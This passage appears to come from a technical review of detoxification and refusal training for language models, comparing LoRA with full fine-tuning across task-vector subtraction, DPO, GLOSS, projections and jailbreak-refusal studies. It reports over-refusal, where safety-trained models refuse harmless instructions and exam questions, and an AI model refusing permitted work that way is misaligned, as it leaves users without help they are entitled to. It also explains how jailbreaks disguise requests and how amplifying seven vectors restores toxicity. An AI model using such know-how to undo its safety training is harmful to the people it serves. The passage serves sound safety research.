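Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* that subtracting a whole toxic module also removes useful language skills. (This team is at the Harbin Institute of Technology and did not invent LoRA.) A model needs grammar, vocabulary and some grasp of what came before to write an insult that fits the conversation, so training on insults strengthens these skills too.

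The GPT-2 experiment gives this objection some support. After full fine-tuning on toxic comments, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia was 16.46, almost the same as before. Subtracting half of the resulting weight change from the original model raised it to 16.94. If the change had contained only toxicity, reversing half of it would probably not harm predictions of encyclopedia articles more than adding all of it. A plausible reason is that the comments also taught the model something useful about English.

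Hu and colleagues saw much worse damage in LLaMA-7B. They trained one LoRA on ordinary instructions and another on bad answers, then subtracted the second from the first. Above a strength of about 0.6, the model began to repeat itself. In one example, they subtracted a LoRA trained on false answers and asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life. At strength 0.6, the model chose the tortoise and kept repeating that it moves slowly and steadily. At full strength, it wrote an endless exchange about which animal was more focused. Text also degenerated when they subtracted a toxic LoRA too strongly.

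GPT-2 large had still worked after its LoRA was subtracted at full strength, so the limit depends on the model and the module. Hu and colleagues' baseline also removes more than the Alpaca test did, because it subtracts the toxic module itself. In the Alpaca test, Zhang and colleagues subtracted only the difference between a toxic module and the ordinary module it was trained from, so much of what the two share was not subtracted.

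### Extraction before subtraction

The remedy, Ext-Sub, splits the toxic module into a part it shares with the ordinary module and a remainder, then subtracts only the remainder. It multiplies each LoRA's two factors to get the full matrix BA and treats each row as a vector. Suppose the ordinary module has the row v⁺ = (1, 0) and the toxic module has v⁻ = (0, 1) in the same position.

1. Scale both rows to length one and add them. These two already have length one, and their sum is (1, 1). Hu and colleagues take this halfway direction to represent general ability.
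2. Project the toxic row onto that direction, which gives (0.5, 0.5). This is the part to keep.
3. Subtract it from the toxic row: (0, 1) − (0.5, 0.5) = (−0.5, 0.5). This is the part to remove.
4. Subtract the result from the ordinary row. At strength 1, this gives (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, −0.5).

Direct subtraction at the same strength would give (1, −1). Ext-Sub removes half as much of the toxic direction and lengthens the ordinary one by half. This is no accident of the example. For any two rows that don't point in exactly opposite directions, the steps reduce to

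v_new = (1 + λ|v⁻| / 2|v⁺|) v⁺ − (λ/2) v⁻

where |v| is the length of a row. Ext-Sub therefore always subtracts half of the toxic row and compensates by strengthening the ordinary row. If the rows have equal length, strength 1 gives 1.5 times the ordinary row minus 0.5 times the toxic one, very close to the 1.4 and 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues used for Alpaca.

Hu and colleagues report that direct subtraction detoxifies somewhat more than Ext-Sub at the same strength. The formula also explains this difference, because Ext-Sub at a strength of 1 removes only as much of the toxic row as direct subtraction at 0.5. The halved strength only partly explains why Ext-Sub is gentler. Even at λ = 2, where Ext-Sub subtracts the entire toxic row, Hu and colleagues saw no degenerate text, presumably because the strengthened ordinary row keeps the model fluent.

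The claim that the halfway direction represents "general ability" is a hypothesis. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so they have no shared part by the usual geometric definition, but Ext-Sub still extracts one.

Hu and colleagues warn that their new module may no longer have a low rank and would then need more storage. The extra storage appears to be small, because the formula rescales the rows of one rank-16 matrix and subtracts a multiple of another. The result has a rank of at most 32, so a developer could store it exactly in a LoRA file twice the size.

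### What Ext-Sub removed and what it cost

Hu and colleagues tested Ext-Sub on LLaMA-7B with two ordinary LoRAs, trained on the instruction collections Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. They used the toxic training pairs and the 200 test instructions from Zhang and colleagues. Half of these instructions are normal, and the percentages below are the shares of toxic answers across all 200. The capability score averages six results from MMLU, GSM (school mathematics problems) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks).

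| Ordinary module | Method | Strength | Toxic answers | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | none | n/a | 12.5% | 25.1 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | direct subtraction | 0.4 | 10.0% | 24.5 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Ext-Sub | 1.0 | 9.0% | 24.1 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Ext-Sub | 2.0 | 6.0% | 22.6 |
| WizardLM | none | n/a | 14.5% | 25.0 |
| WizardLM | direct subtraction | 0.2 | 16.0% | 25.1 |
| WizardLM | Ext-Sub | 1.0 | 13.5% | 24.2 |
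| WizardLM | Ext-Sub | 1.4 | 10.5% | 23.7 |

Ext-Sub reached lower toxicity than direct subtraction, whose strength Hu and colleagues had to keep low to avoid repetitive text. In each method's best result on Alpaca-GPT4, however, 12 of 200 answers were toxic with Ext-Sub and 20 with direct subtraction, a difference that could be due to chance. Ext-Sub's advantage was also small in two other settings. With prefixes in place of LoRAs, direct subtraction lowered the share of toxic answers from 13.5% to 11.0%, and Ext-Sub lowered it to 10.0%. On OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, direct subtraction lowered the share from 15.0% to 13.0%, and Ext-Sub lowered it to 11.5%.

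Ext-Sub lowered capability scores as well as toxicity. On Alpaca-GPT4, the strongest setting halved toxicity, but accuracy fell from 31.4% to 25.9% on BBH without written reasoning and from 11.5% to 6.5% on the mathematics problems with written reasoning. At roughly equal toxicity, 10.0% and 9.0%, the two methods had nearly equal capability scores. Ext-Sub seems useful because it lets a developer reduce toxicity further before the text breaks down, but the trade-off with capability seems to be the same.

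Hu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of subtraction significantly reduces general ability. Their main test used modules trained on false answers, and the average score fell by at most half a point. The losses after removing toxicity are larger. LLaMA-7B was also weak at these tasks before subtraction. Its MMLU accuracy was about 33%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so it had little ability to lose.

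They then subtracted two modules, one for toxicity and one for false answers. The order can't matter with direct subtraction, but it can with Ext-Sub, because the first operation changes the module that the second uses to work out the shared part. On Alpaca-GPT4, the two orders left 7.0% and 5.0% of answers toxic, a difference of only four answers, so it is unclear whether the order matters in practice.

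### Comparing a toxic module with many others

Hu and colleagues use a single comparison to estimate what a toxic module shares with ordinary text. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, compare the toxic module with a pool of modules trained on other material, because whatever it shares with them is unlikely to be toxicity. They started with toxic versions of Llama-2-7B and collected other people's fine-tuned versions of the same model, including ones trained on physics problems, questions about the Roman Empire and general instructions.

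The method compares the directions in which each module can change a layer's output. Suppose the toxic module can change it along the x and y axes, and a physics module along the x and z axes. Because they share the x axis, the method removes the x component from the toxic module and subtracts only the y component from the model. Directions in real modules rarely match exactly, so the method treats two directions as shared if the angle between them is less than about 23 degrees.

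Unlike Ext-Sub, this method treats perpendicular directions as entirely separate. When Damirchi and colleagues required directions to match more closely, the method classified shared skills as toxic, and accuracy on unrelated tasks fell sharply as they raised the subtraction strength.

The two toxic modules were trained on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities that are often hateful without containing slurs. The capability score is the average of four benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and question answering. The last row gives two capability scores, one for each toxic module.

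| Method | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama-2-7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic module subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 / 34.7 |

Subtracting only the unique part left the model less toxic and more capable than plain subtraction did. This is stronger evidence for Hu and colleagues' objection than their own results, where lower toxicity came with lower capability. Plain subtraction lowered capability by 4.4 points, mostly in reasoning, where accuracy fell from 39.0% to 30.1%. Accuracy in mathematics did not fall. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the weak result on ToxiGen to the shared part, which makes stronger subtraction reduce capability too much.

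Capability also fell more slowly with increasing strength as Damirchi and colleagues added modules to the pool, and it fell fastest when the pool held only two chat models. This would be expected if each new module helps identify a little more of the ordinary skill. The need for a large pool limits the method to models with many fine-tuned versions, such as Llama-2-7B, and a company's newest model may have none.

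Damirchi and colleagues trained the toxic modules with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that also trains the lengths of the columns of each weight matrix, at a rank of 256. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the two thin matrices at this rank have 12.5% as many numbers as the full matrix, compared with 0.78% at rank 16. They did not test a fully fine-tuned toxic model, so their results don't show whether a low rank helps. Their training and test texts also came from the same two collections, which probably makes the reduction in toxicity look larger than it would be on other text.

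### Limits on reuse, and other skills

A toxic LoRA works only on the model it was trained for, because its matrices must match the shape and meaning of that model's weights. *UniDetox* names this as a main drawback of task arithmetic and notes that the best strength also differs between models. Each new model therefore needs its own toxic training and its own search for λ. Both take little compute with LoRA, but someone still has to build a deliberately abusive version of every model. Some newer methods avoid this step, such as *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which removes toxic directions from the weights without training a toxic module.

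*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) applies the same operation to models that control robots. The researchers trained a LoRA on a single task and subtracted it from a model that had learned several. They looked for the smallest strength at which the robot never succeeded at the unwanted task, then checked its success at the others. Subtraction reliably removed the unwanted skill but often made the robot worse at other tasks. Zhang and colleagues had instead chosen the strength by first fixing how much damage to permit, and they measured that damage only on encyclopedia articles.

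## Preference tuning and the removal of toxic directions

Preference tuning uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one polite and one toxic, and trains the model to favour the polite one. Unlike subtraction, it doesn't require a deliberately abusive version of the model.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference tuning, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For a prompt w with a polite continuation y₊ and a toxic continuation y₋, let

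P = π(y₊ | w) / π₀(y₊ | w) and N = π(y₋ | w) / π₀(y₋ | w)

Here π stands for probabilities under the model in training and π₀ for those under the frozen copy. P is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the polite continuation, and N is the same factor for the toxic one. The loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Before training, P and N are both 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and halves that of the toxic one, P/N is 4 and the loss falls to 0.626.

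Because only the ratio P/N matters, training can also lower the loss by making both continuations less probable, as long as the toxic one's probability falls by a larger factor. DPO works with any choice of trainable weights, so developers can train the whole model or only a LoRA. Developers also use DPO to teach chat models to refuse dangerous requests.

### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to all the weights of GPT-2 medium. They created 24,576 preference pairs by prompting GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia, though training needed only about 6,000 of them. Each pair contained GPT-2's most likely continuation and a toxic one produced by steering GPT-2 with PPLM. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Held-out perplexity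 on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.34, an increase in loss of 0.073 nats per token.

To see what had changed, Lee and colleagues wrote each feed-forward layer as a sum:

FFN(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 pairs of key and value vectors. How strongly the layer adds a value vector depends on how well the hidden state matches its key. The researchers trained a probe, a vector of 1,024 numbers that separates toxic from harmless comments, and looked for value vectors that point in the same direction. Some of these value vectors make swearwords more likely, and another promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

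DPO barely changed the toxic vectors or the rest of the model, but the toxic vectors fired less. Earlier layers added a small offset to the hidden state, which moved it away from the toxic keys. The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors, most of which pointed in the opposite direction to the offset. Lee and colleagues explain this by GPT-2's activation function, which gives inactive neurons slightly negative values and so reverses the direction of what their value vectors add.

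If the toxic vectors are still in the model, it should be easy to make the model toxic again. Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic key vectors, out of about 98,000 in the model, by ten. Average toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity stayed at 23.30.

They also tried a much simpler intervention than DPO, subtracting a multiple of the probe vector from the last hidden state. When they chose the multiple to give about the same perplexity as DPO (23.56), toxicity fell to 0.245. Subtracting this one vector therefore achieved about 85% of the reduction that DPO achieved by training the whole model.

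### English pairs, seventeen languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six larger models on the same 24,576 English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. The test used about 1,000 prompts per language, all meant to provoke toxic text, and the models continued each prompt 25 times. The table gives the median perplexity of the outputs, which the researchers computed with a separate multilingual model.

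| Model | What was trained | Toxicity probability before | After | Output perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | all weights | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | all weights | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.56 | 25.38 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | QLoRA | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | QLoRA | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.31 | 17.01 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | QLoRA | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
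| Aya-23, 8 billion | QLoRA | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

Training on English pairs lowered toxicity in every language, though in mGPT it worked least well for Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity had a correlation of 0.73 with how closely the model's internal representation of a sentence matched that of its English translation. They also found individual value vectors in mGPT that promote sexual words in several languages at once, which helps to explain why English pairs are enough.

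Some of the rise in perplexity is probably harmless. About 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words, and an insult is often the more predictable continuation of such a prompt.

Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned only the two models below two billion weights. For all those with seven or eight billion, they used QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. In the table, the fully fine-tuned models lose more toxicity and the QLoRA models lose less fluency, but we cannot attribute these differences to the training method because they could come from model size. Even the two BLOOM models differ in both size and method.

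In a side experiment, Li and colleagues trained the smaller BLOOM with both full fine-tuning and QLoRA, using the same settings and number of steps, and the QLoRA version remained more toxic. They attribute this to its smaller number of trainable parameters. Another possible reason is the shared learning rate of 0.00001, since LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. In a separate test on mGPT, higher learning rates removed more toxicity and raised perplexity. The QLoRA version of BLOOM may therefore have kept more toxicity but had a smaller rise in perplexity, which can't be checked without its perplexity score.

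The study also can't show which method causes more forgetting. Li and colleagues measured general ability only for the BLOOM model with 7.1 billion weights, in four languages. No score changed by more than 0.7 points, but the model's MMLU scores were already close to chance, at 27% to 29%.

### Deleting toxic vectors does little

Finding and deleting the toxic value vectors, a shortcut suggested by the GPT-2 results, reduced toxicity only slightly when tested. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the average Detoxify score by 0.08 on GPT-2 medium and 0.04 on a small Qwen3 model. Mayne, Yang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, in *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*.

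This narrows the account by Lee and colleagues without refuting it. Amplifying seven vectors was enough to make the model toxic again, but the model can evidently be toxic without them, so bypassing such vectors can explain only part of what DPO does.

The label "toxic vector" is also misleading, because a vector's effect depends on the sign of its activation. According to *Projecting Out the Malice*, vectors that promote swearwords when their activation is positive promote harmless words when it is negative. Some vectors that appear harmless promote swearwords when their activation is negative, so a model can produce an insult using vectors that a search for toxic vectors would miss.

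The sign of a neuron's activation may also explain a seemingly contrary result. In mGPT, Li and colleagues intervened on 36 of 196,608 neurons and lowered average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. They subtracted a fixed amount from each activation rather than switching the neurons off. The subtraction can make an activation negative, in which case the neuron makes toxic words less likely.

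### GLOSS

If many vectors can combine to produce toxic text, it makes more sense to remove the directions they have in common. GLOSS, the method that *Projecting Out the Malice* introduces, does this without training the model:

1. The researchers run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and record the output of every feed-forward layer. For each layer, they subtract the non-toxic outputs from the toxic ones and use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the strongest few differences.
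2. They convert each direction into the words it promotes and count how many are on a list of bad words. This step discards directions from layers where the difference is mostly noise.
3. They keep the directions with unusually high scores, from whichever layers they come, and reduce them to a small set of perpendicular directions v₁ to v_r. These span the "global toxic subspace".
4. They remove this subspace from the output matrix W of each feed-forward layer in a chosen range:

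W_new = (I − Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ) W

Suppose the only toxic direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would add (2, 1) to the hidden state. The toxic part has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edit subtracts 2v, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), a vector perpendicular to v. The edited layers can no longer add anything in the toxic direction, whatever the input.

ProFS, an earlier method, also removes toxic directions but finds them separately for each layer. On Qwen3, this works poorly near the bottom and top of the model, where the strongest difference between toxic and harmless sentences corresponds to words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". In the middle layers, it corresponds to swearwords, and neighbouring layers have almost the same direction.

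The table gives the average Detoxify score on the 1,199 provocative prompts, followed by held-out perplexity on Wikipedia text. Supervised fine-tuning used the same data as DPO.

| Model | Untreated | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 / 11.85 | 0.441 / 12.83 | 0.368 / 12.85 | 0.277 / 14.67 | 0.262 / 14.03 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 / 13.24 | 0.429 / 13.18 | 0.367 / 13.96 | 0.374 / 14.53 | 0.283 / 14.27 |
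| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.60 | 0.415 / 10.73 | 0.392 / 11.28 | 0.317 / 12.47 | 0.253 / 11.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 / 9.71 | 0.368 / 10.88 | 0.275 / 10.71 | 0.296 / 11.59 | 0.245 / 11.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 / 15.76 | 0.387 / 15.86 | 0.291 / 15.16 | 0.231 / 18.76 | 0.228 / 17.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.67 | 0.416 / 9.53 | 0.292 / 9.92 | 0.227 / 10.75 | 0.214 / 10.14 |

GLOSS left every model less toxic than DPO did, but with higher perplexity. On Qwen3-8B, the perplexities were nearly equal and GLOSS reduced toxicity much further. On Gemma-2-9B, GLOSS had a smaller lead in toxicity and its perplexity was more than two points higher, so the table doesn't show which method is better there. GLOSS had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than ProFS on all six models.

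*Projecting Out the Malice* specifies LoRA with rank 64 "for larger models" but doesn't name them, so it is unclear which fine-tuning baselines were low-rank. Most or all of them probably were, since even the smallest model in the table has four billion weights. The table therefore can't show how GLOSS compares with full fine-tuning.

The baselines may also have been weak. DPO was trained on 2,000 pairs, while Lee and colleagues had needed about 6,000 for a much smaller model. The researchers chose the GLOSS threshold and range of layers separately for each model but used default settings for DPO. However, the perplexity test probably favours DPO, because DPO's training pairs were made using a method that starts from Wikipedia sentences. This could be why DPO lowered perplexity on Gemma-2-9B.

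A method that changes no weights did about as well as GLOSS on two of the models, with toxicity of 0.243 on Qwen3-8B and 0.248 on Llama-3.1-8B. The model checks its own answer, tries again up to three times if the answer is harmful, and refuses if it still is. Perplexity hardly changed, but as with rejection sampling, perplexity on existing text doesn't measure the effect of such a filter.

GLOSS ranks directions by their association with bad words, and Detoxify is sensitive to swearing, so Detoxify is a favorable test for GLOSS. The printed examples show that threatening or repetitive text can still score low. After the edit, Qwen3-14B continued a prompt about an assault with a man who "tried to kiss her" and a frightened woman, and Detoxify scored the continuation at only 0.172. Qwen3-8B avoided an insult by repeating "I'm not interested in your business" four times, which scored 0.012.

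### Projection at the last layer

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, leave the weights alone and remove toxic directions from the hidden state while the model writes. They let a model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and mask each token of the result in turn. If the toxicity score drops enough without a token, they count that token as toxic. They then compute how the last hidden state h would have to change to make each toxic token more likely. With w_j for the output vector of token j and p_j for its probability, this gradient for a token y is

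w_y − Σ_j p_j w_j

which is the output vector of the toxic word minus the average output vector of all the words the model was considering. The strongest directions among these gradients form the toxic subspace. If Q is the projection onto it, the model continues with h − βQh instead of h, where β between 0 and 1 sets the strength. The method uses gradients to find the directions but trains nothing.

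The next table gives average Detoxify scores as percentages, followed by held-out perplexity. DETOX is another name for ProFS.

| Model | Untreated | Last-layer projection | DETOX | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39 / 7.71 | 31.39 / 9.19 | 34.78 / 8.94 | 29.68 / 9.23 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29 / 8.96 | 25.94 / 12.18 | 28.73 / 10.52 | 26.24 / 10.76 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.89 / 13.35 | 36.21 / 15.31 | 42.33 / 16.01 | 33.99 / 17.48 |
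| GPT-2 medium | 54.25 / 30.01 | 53.93 / 30.16 | 24.49 / 33.46 | 24.61 / 34.19 |

Singh and colleagues' method raised perplexity by 15% on GPT-J, 19% on Mistral-7B and 36% on its fine-tuned version, although they conclude that it doesn't increase perplexity. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks changed by at most 0.4 points. Avoiding a few directions associated with swearwords probably has little effect on a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, even if it makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

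The method failed on GPT-2 medium. Singh and colleagues blame the model's small size, which is hard to accept because DETOX more than halved the same model's toxicity, and Lee and colleagues had nearly halved it by subtracting one vector from the same last layer. The projection may have failed because it removes only what the hidden state already contains in the toxic directions, which could be very little in GPT-2 medium, whereas subtracting a fixed vector pushes the hidden state away from toxicity even if it contained none. Perplexity also barely changed, which suggests that the projection hardly altered anything.

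Much of the damage is avoidable on larger models. When Singh and colleagues used a classifier to apply stronger projections only where it predicted toxic text, Mistral-7B's toxicity fell further, to 28.60, and perplexity rose only to 8.58.

### Changing the prompt's vectors

The search by Saglam and Kalogerias, which adjusts the vectors of a user's prompt until the continuation scores as non-toxic, doesn't touch the weights or the later hidden states directly. It treats the model and the toxicity scorer together as a function Φ that takes the prompt's vectors X and returns a score. Nobody can differentiate Perspective, so the method estimates the gradient from n random perturbations U_i of size μ:

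g = (1/n) Σ_i [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] U_i

Perturbations count positively toward g if they raise the score and negatively if they lower it, so a step against g should make the continuation less toxic. Eight or sixteen perturbations per step were enough, although X can contain tens of thousands of numbers. The new vectors stayed so close to the old ones that converting them back to words always gave the original prompt.

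The method is less impressive on Llama-3.1-8B than on GPT-2 large. The share of provocative prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of three fell from 61.7% to 6.0%, and output perplexity rose from 3.54 to 5.21. With RAD, which uses a trained reward model to favour polite tokens, the share fell to 9.8% at almost the same perplexity. When Detoxify scored the same text, the two methods were nearly tied, with average maximum toxicities of 0.123 and 0.127.

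When sampling is more random, a single continuation no longer gives a reliable score, so the search needs more computation. In this case, Saglam and Kalogerias averaged eight continuations for each evaluation, or 72 per step. With this change, GPT-2 large produced no toxic continuations in 25 tries on any of the prompts, but perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

### How small an update detoxification needs

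Although GLOSS involves no training, its edit has the same form as a LoRA. With the toxic directions as the columns of a matrix V, the new weight matrix is

W_new = W − V(VᵀW)

The edited weight matrix is W + BA, with B = −V and A = VᵀW, so the rank of the update BA is at most the number of toxic directions. That number was between 5 and 14 across models whose hidden states have a few thousand dimensions, and it was eight for Qwen3-8B. The edit changes more than twenty layers of Qwen3-8B, but they all share the same V, so the original weights and the 8 × 4096 = 32,768 entries of V determine the whole edit. It lowered average toxicity by 44%.

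A LoRA of rank 64 therefore has more than enough rank for an update of this kind, provided that it covers the feed-forward output matrices. Where DPO with LoRA removed less toxicity than GLOSS or full fine-tuning, insufficient rank is not the most likely reason. The amount of data, the learning rate or the number of steps could each have limited the reduction, but none of these experiments varied the rank to check.

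Full DPO changed nearly every weight in GPT-2 medium, but each by very little, and the combined effect was a fairly consistent shift of the hidden state. Lee and colleagues wondered whether training only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, could produce the same shift. They did not test this, which would require training about a thousand numbers per layer.

Removing only a few directions can still damage a model. In a GLOSS control experiment, removing eight random directions from Qwen3-8B, all perpendicular to the toxic ones, did not lower toxicity and raised perplexity from 10.60 to 13.83, far more than removing the toxic directions did. Finding the right directions also takes data. With 50 sentence pairs instead of 500, GLOSS lowered toxicity only to 0.428 and raised perplexity to 13.20.

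The evidence for very small updates also covers only moderate detoxification. GLOSS reduced average toxicity by 38% to 54%, and removing more directions lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity. Full DPO on mGPT lowered toxicity probability by more than 90%, but this was a different measure, and fluency clearly declined. A low-rank update might reduce toxicity as much, but testing that would require training the same model with both methods, using a suitable learning rate for each.

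## LoRA refusal training on chat and reasoning models

In the most direct recent comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning, researchers train chat models to refuse harmful requests rather than to produce fewer insults when continuing text. For this refusal training, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a safe answer, usually a refusal, and train the model to predict that answer token by token.

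Results on refusals can't be compared with the older toxicity figures. The usual score is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that get an answer that a classifier such as Llama Guard rates as unsafe. The model normally answers each request once, so the score is not a maximum over 25 tries. Polite but dangerous answers count as failures, although they would pass a toxicity test. Many test requests are also jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play, to get past the model's training.

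A model can also score perfectly by refusing everything. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard rates the refusal of a harmless request as safe. Such over-refusal therefore needs its own test. The most common one is XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

### Full training and LoRA on chat models

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers written by GPT-4. Some full fine-tuning runs also included 12,000 ordinary instructions, the usual remedy for forgetting, while the LoRA runs used only the safety data.

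The table shows three capability scores and harmful compliance on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4o scores out of 10.

| Model | Refusal training | Harmful compliance | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.05% | 70.43 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | full | 0.05% | 67.22 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
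| Qwen2.5-7B | full, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.84 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.47 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.41 | 42.0 | 7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 56.70% | 56.81 | 10.0 | 6.55 |
| Mistral-7B | full | 0.00% | 6.25 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
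| Mistral-7B | full, mixed data | 29.35% | 55.50 | 14.4 | 5.83 |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.36 | 12.6 | 6.20 |

On Qwen, full training on safety data removed almost all harmful compliance but lowered the mathematics score by 10.8 points, too large a drop to be chance with 500 problems. LoRA lowered it by one point, but the model still answered 7.80% of harmful requests, so the two methods aren't compared at the same level of safety. The comparison with full training on mixed data is more informative because LoRA had less than half the harmful compliance and also scored higher on all three capability measures.

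The Llama results come closest to a matched comparison. Harmful compliance was 0.05% after full training and 0.45% after LoRA, a negligible difference, but the LoRA model scored 13 points higher in mathematics. The pattern held on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the MATH-500 score fell from 74.8 to 59.4 after full training and to 71.0 after LoRA.

Mou and colleagues set the learning rate for LoRA ten times as high as for full fine-tuning because they had found that higher rates caused severe forgetting in full fine-tuning, while lower rates made LoRA learn slowly. Using separate rates is fairer than using a shared one. But the comparison uses only one stopping point for each method, and full fine-tuning on safety data ran for three passes, continuing well after almost no harm was left to remove. A shorter run might have preserved more mathematical ability.

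LoRA's results look weaker with DPO, the preference-tuning method described earlier. On Qwen, full DPO on safety data lowered harmful compliance to 15.95% and the MATH-500 score to 66.4. LoRA kept the score at 71.6 but left harmful compliance at 29.40%. Full DPO on mixed data had nearly the same harmful compliance, 29.95%, and scored 69.2 on MATH-500, a difference from LoRA too small to be reliable on 500 problems. Full DPO on mixed data did better than LoRA on the two other jailbreak tests. Li and colleagues had similarly found that QLoRA removed less toxicity from BLOOM than full DPO did.

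In another experiment, Mou and colleagues imitated a developer who keeps discovering new attacks. They divided the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their data into three groups and trained on them in successive rounds. With LoRA refusal training, Llama's harmful compliance fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then to 5.75% and 1.50%, while its MMLU score dropped by less than a point. The baseline, full DPO, ended at 8.65%. The two methods differ in both the training objective and the trainable weights, so this experiment can't show which difference led to LoRA's lower rate.

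### Lost knowledge or refused questions

Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 9.34. Lost knowledge can't explain the whole drop, because guessing alone would score about 25, so most of the model's answers didn't contain a usable guess.

The scoring rule can explain this. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it started with the letter of the right option, so refusals scored zero, as did correct answers that opened with a sentence. If Llama had kept all its knowledge but followed the format in only 17% of its answers, it would have scored 0.17 × 54.48, or about 9.3. The researchers also read the answers of fully trained models and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions.

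Other scores also suggest that the knowledge survived. Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, fell only from 68.63 to 66.28. After full DPO on safety data, Llama scored 11.83 on MMLU, but its mathematics score did not change. When full DPO covered the same attacks in three rounds, MMLU fell only to 44.65. Full refusal training on mixed data raised MMLU to 63.41, nine points above the untreated model, which suggests that the untreated model was already losing points because of the format.

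Some of the damage may still be real. In one printed example, the model after full DPO ignored the required format and also chose the wrong option. Over-refusal is also a poor explanation for Qwen's loss in mathematics, because adding 12,000 ordinary instructions raised the score only from 60.4 to 61.4. However, the answers to those instructions had their own style, so adding them might have reduced refusals while still disrupting how the model works through problems.

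A better test would compare the probabilities the model gives to the four option letters, which doesn't depend on how it opens its answer, and would count refusals separately. Although a refused exam question is as useless to a user as a wrong answer, the difference matters to developers because a few harmless training examples may fix over-refusal but can't restore lost knowledge.

### LoRA and the model's own directions

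To explain why LoRA did less damage, Mou and colleagues compared the directions in which the update and the original weights act. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as

W₀ = U₀ S₀ V₀ᵀ

The columns of V₀ are the input directions to which the matrix responds, and S₀ gives the strength of each response. The update ΔW has its own input directions, V_Δ. If the two sets are nearly orthogonal, so that V_Δᵀ V₀ is close to zero, ΔW has almost no effect on inputs in the original directions, and refusal training would leave ordinary processing largely unchanged.

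They measured the largest overlap between the eight strongest directions of each matrix, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. On harmless instructions, LoRA refusal training also shifted the hidden states less than full refusal training did, but on jailbreaks it shifted them more. Update size can't explain this, because LoRA's update was larger in most layers.

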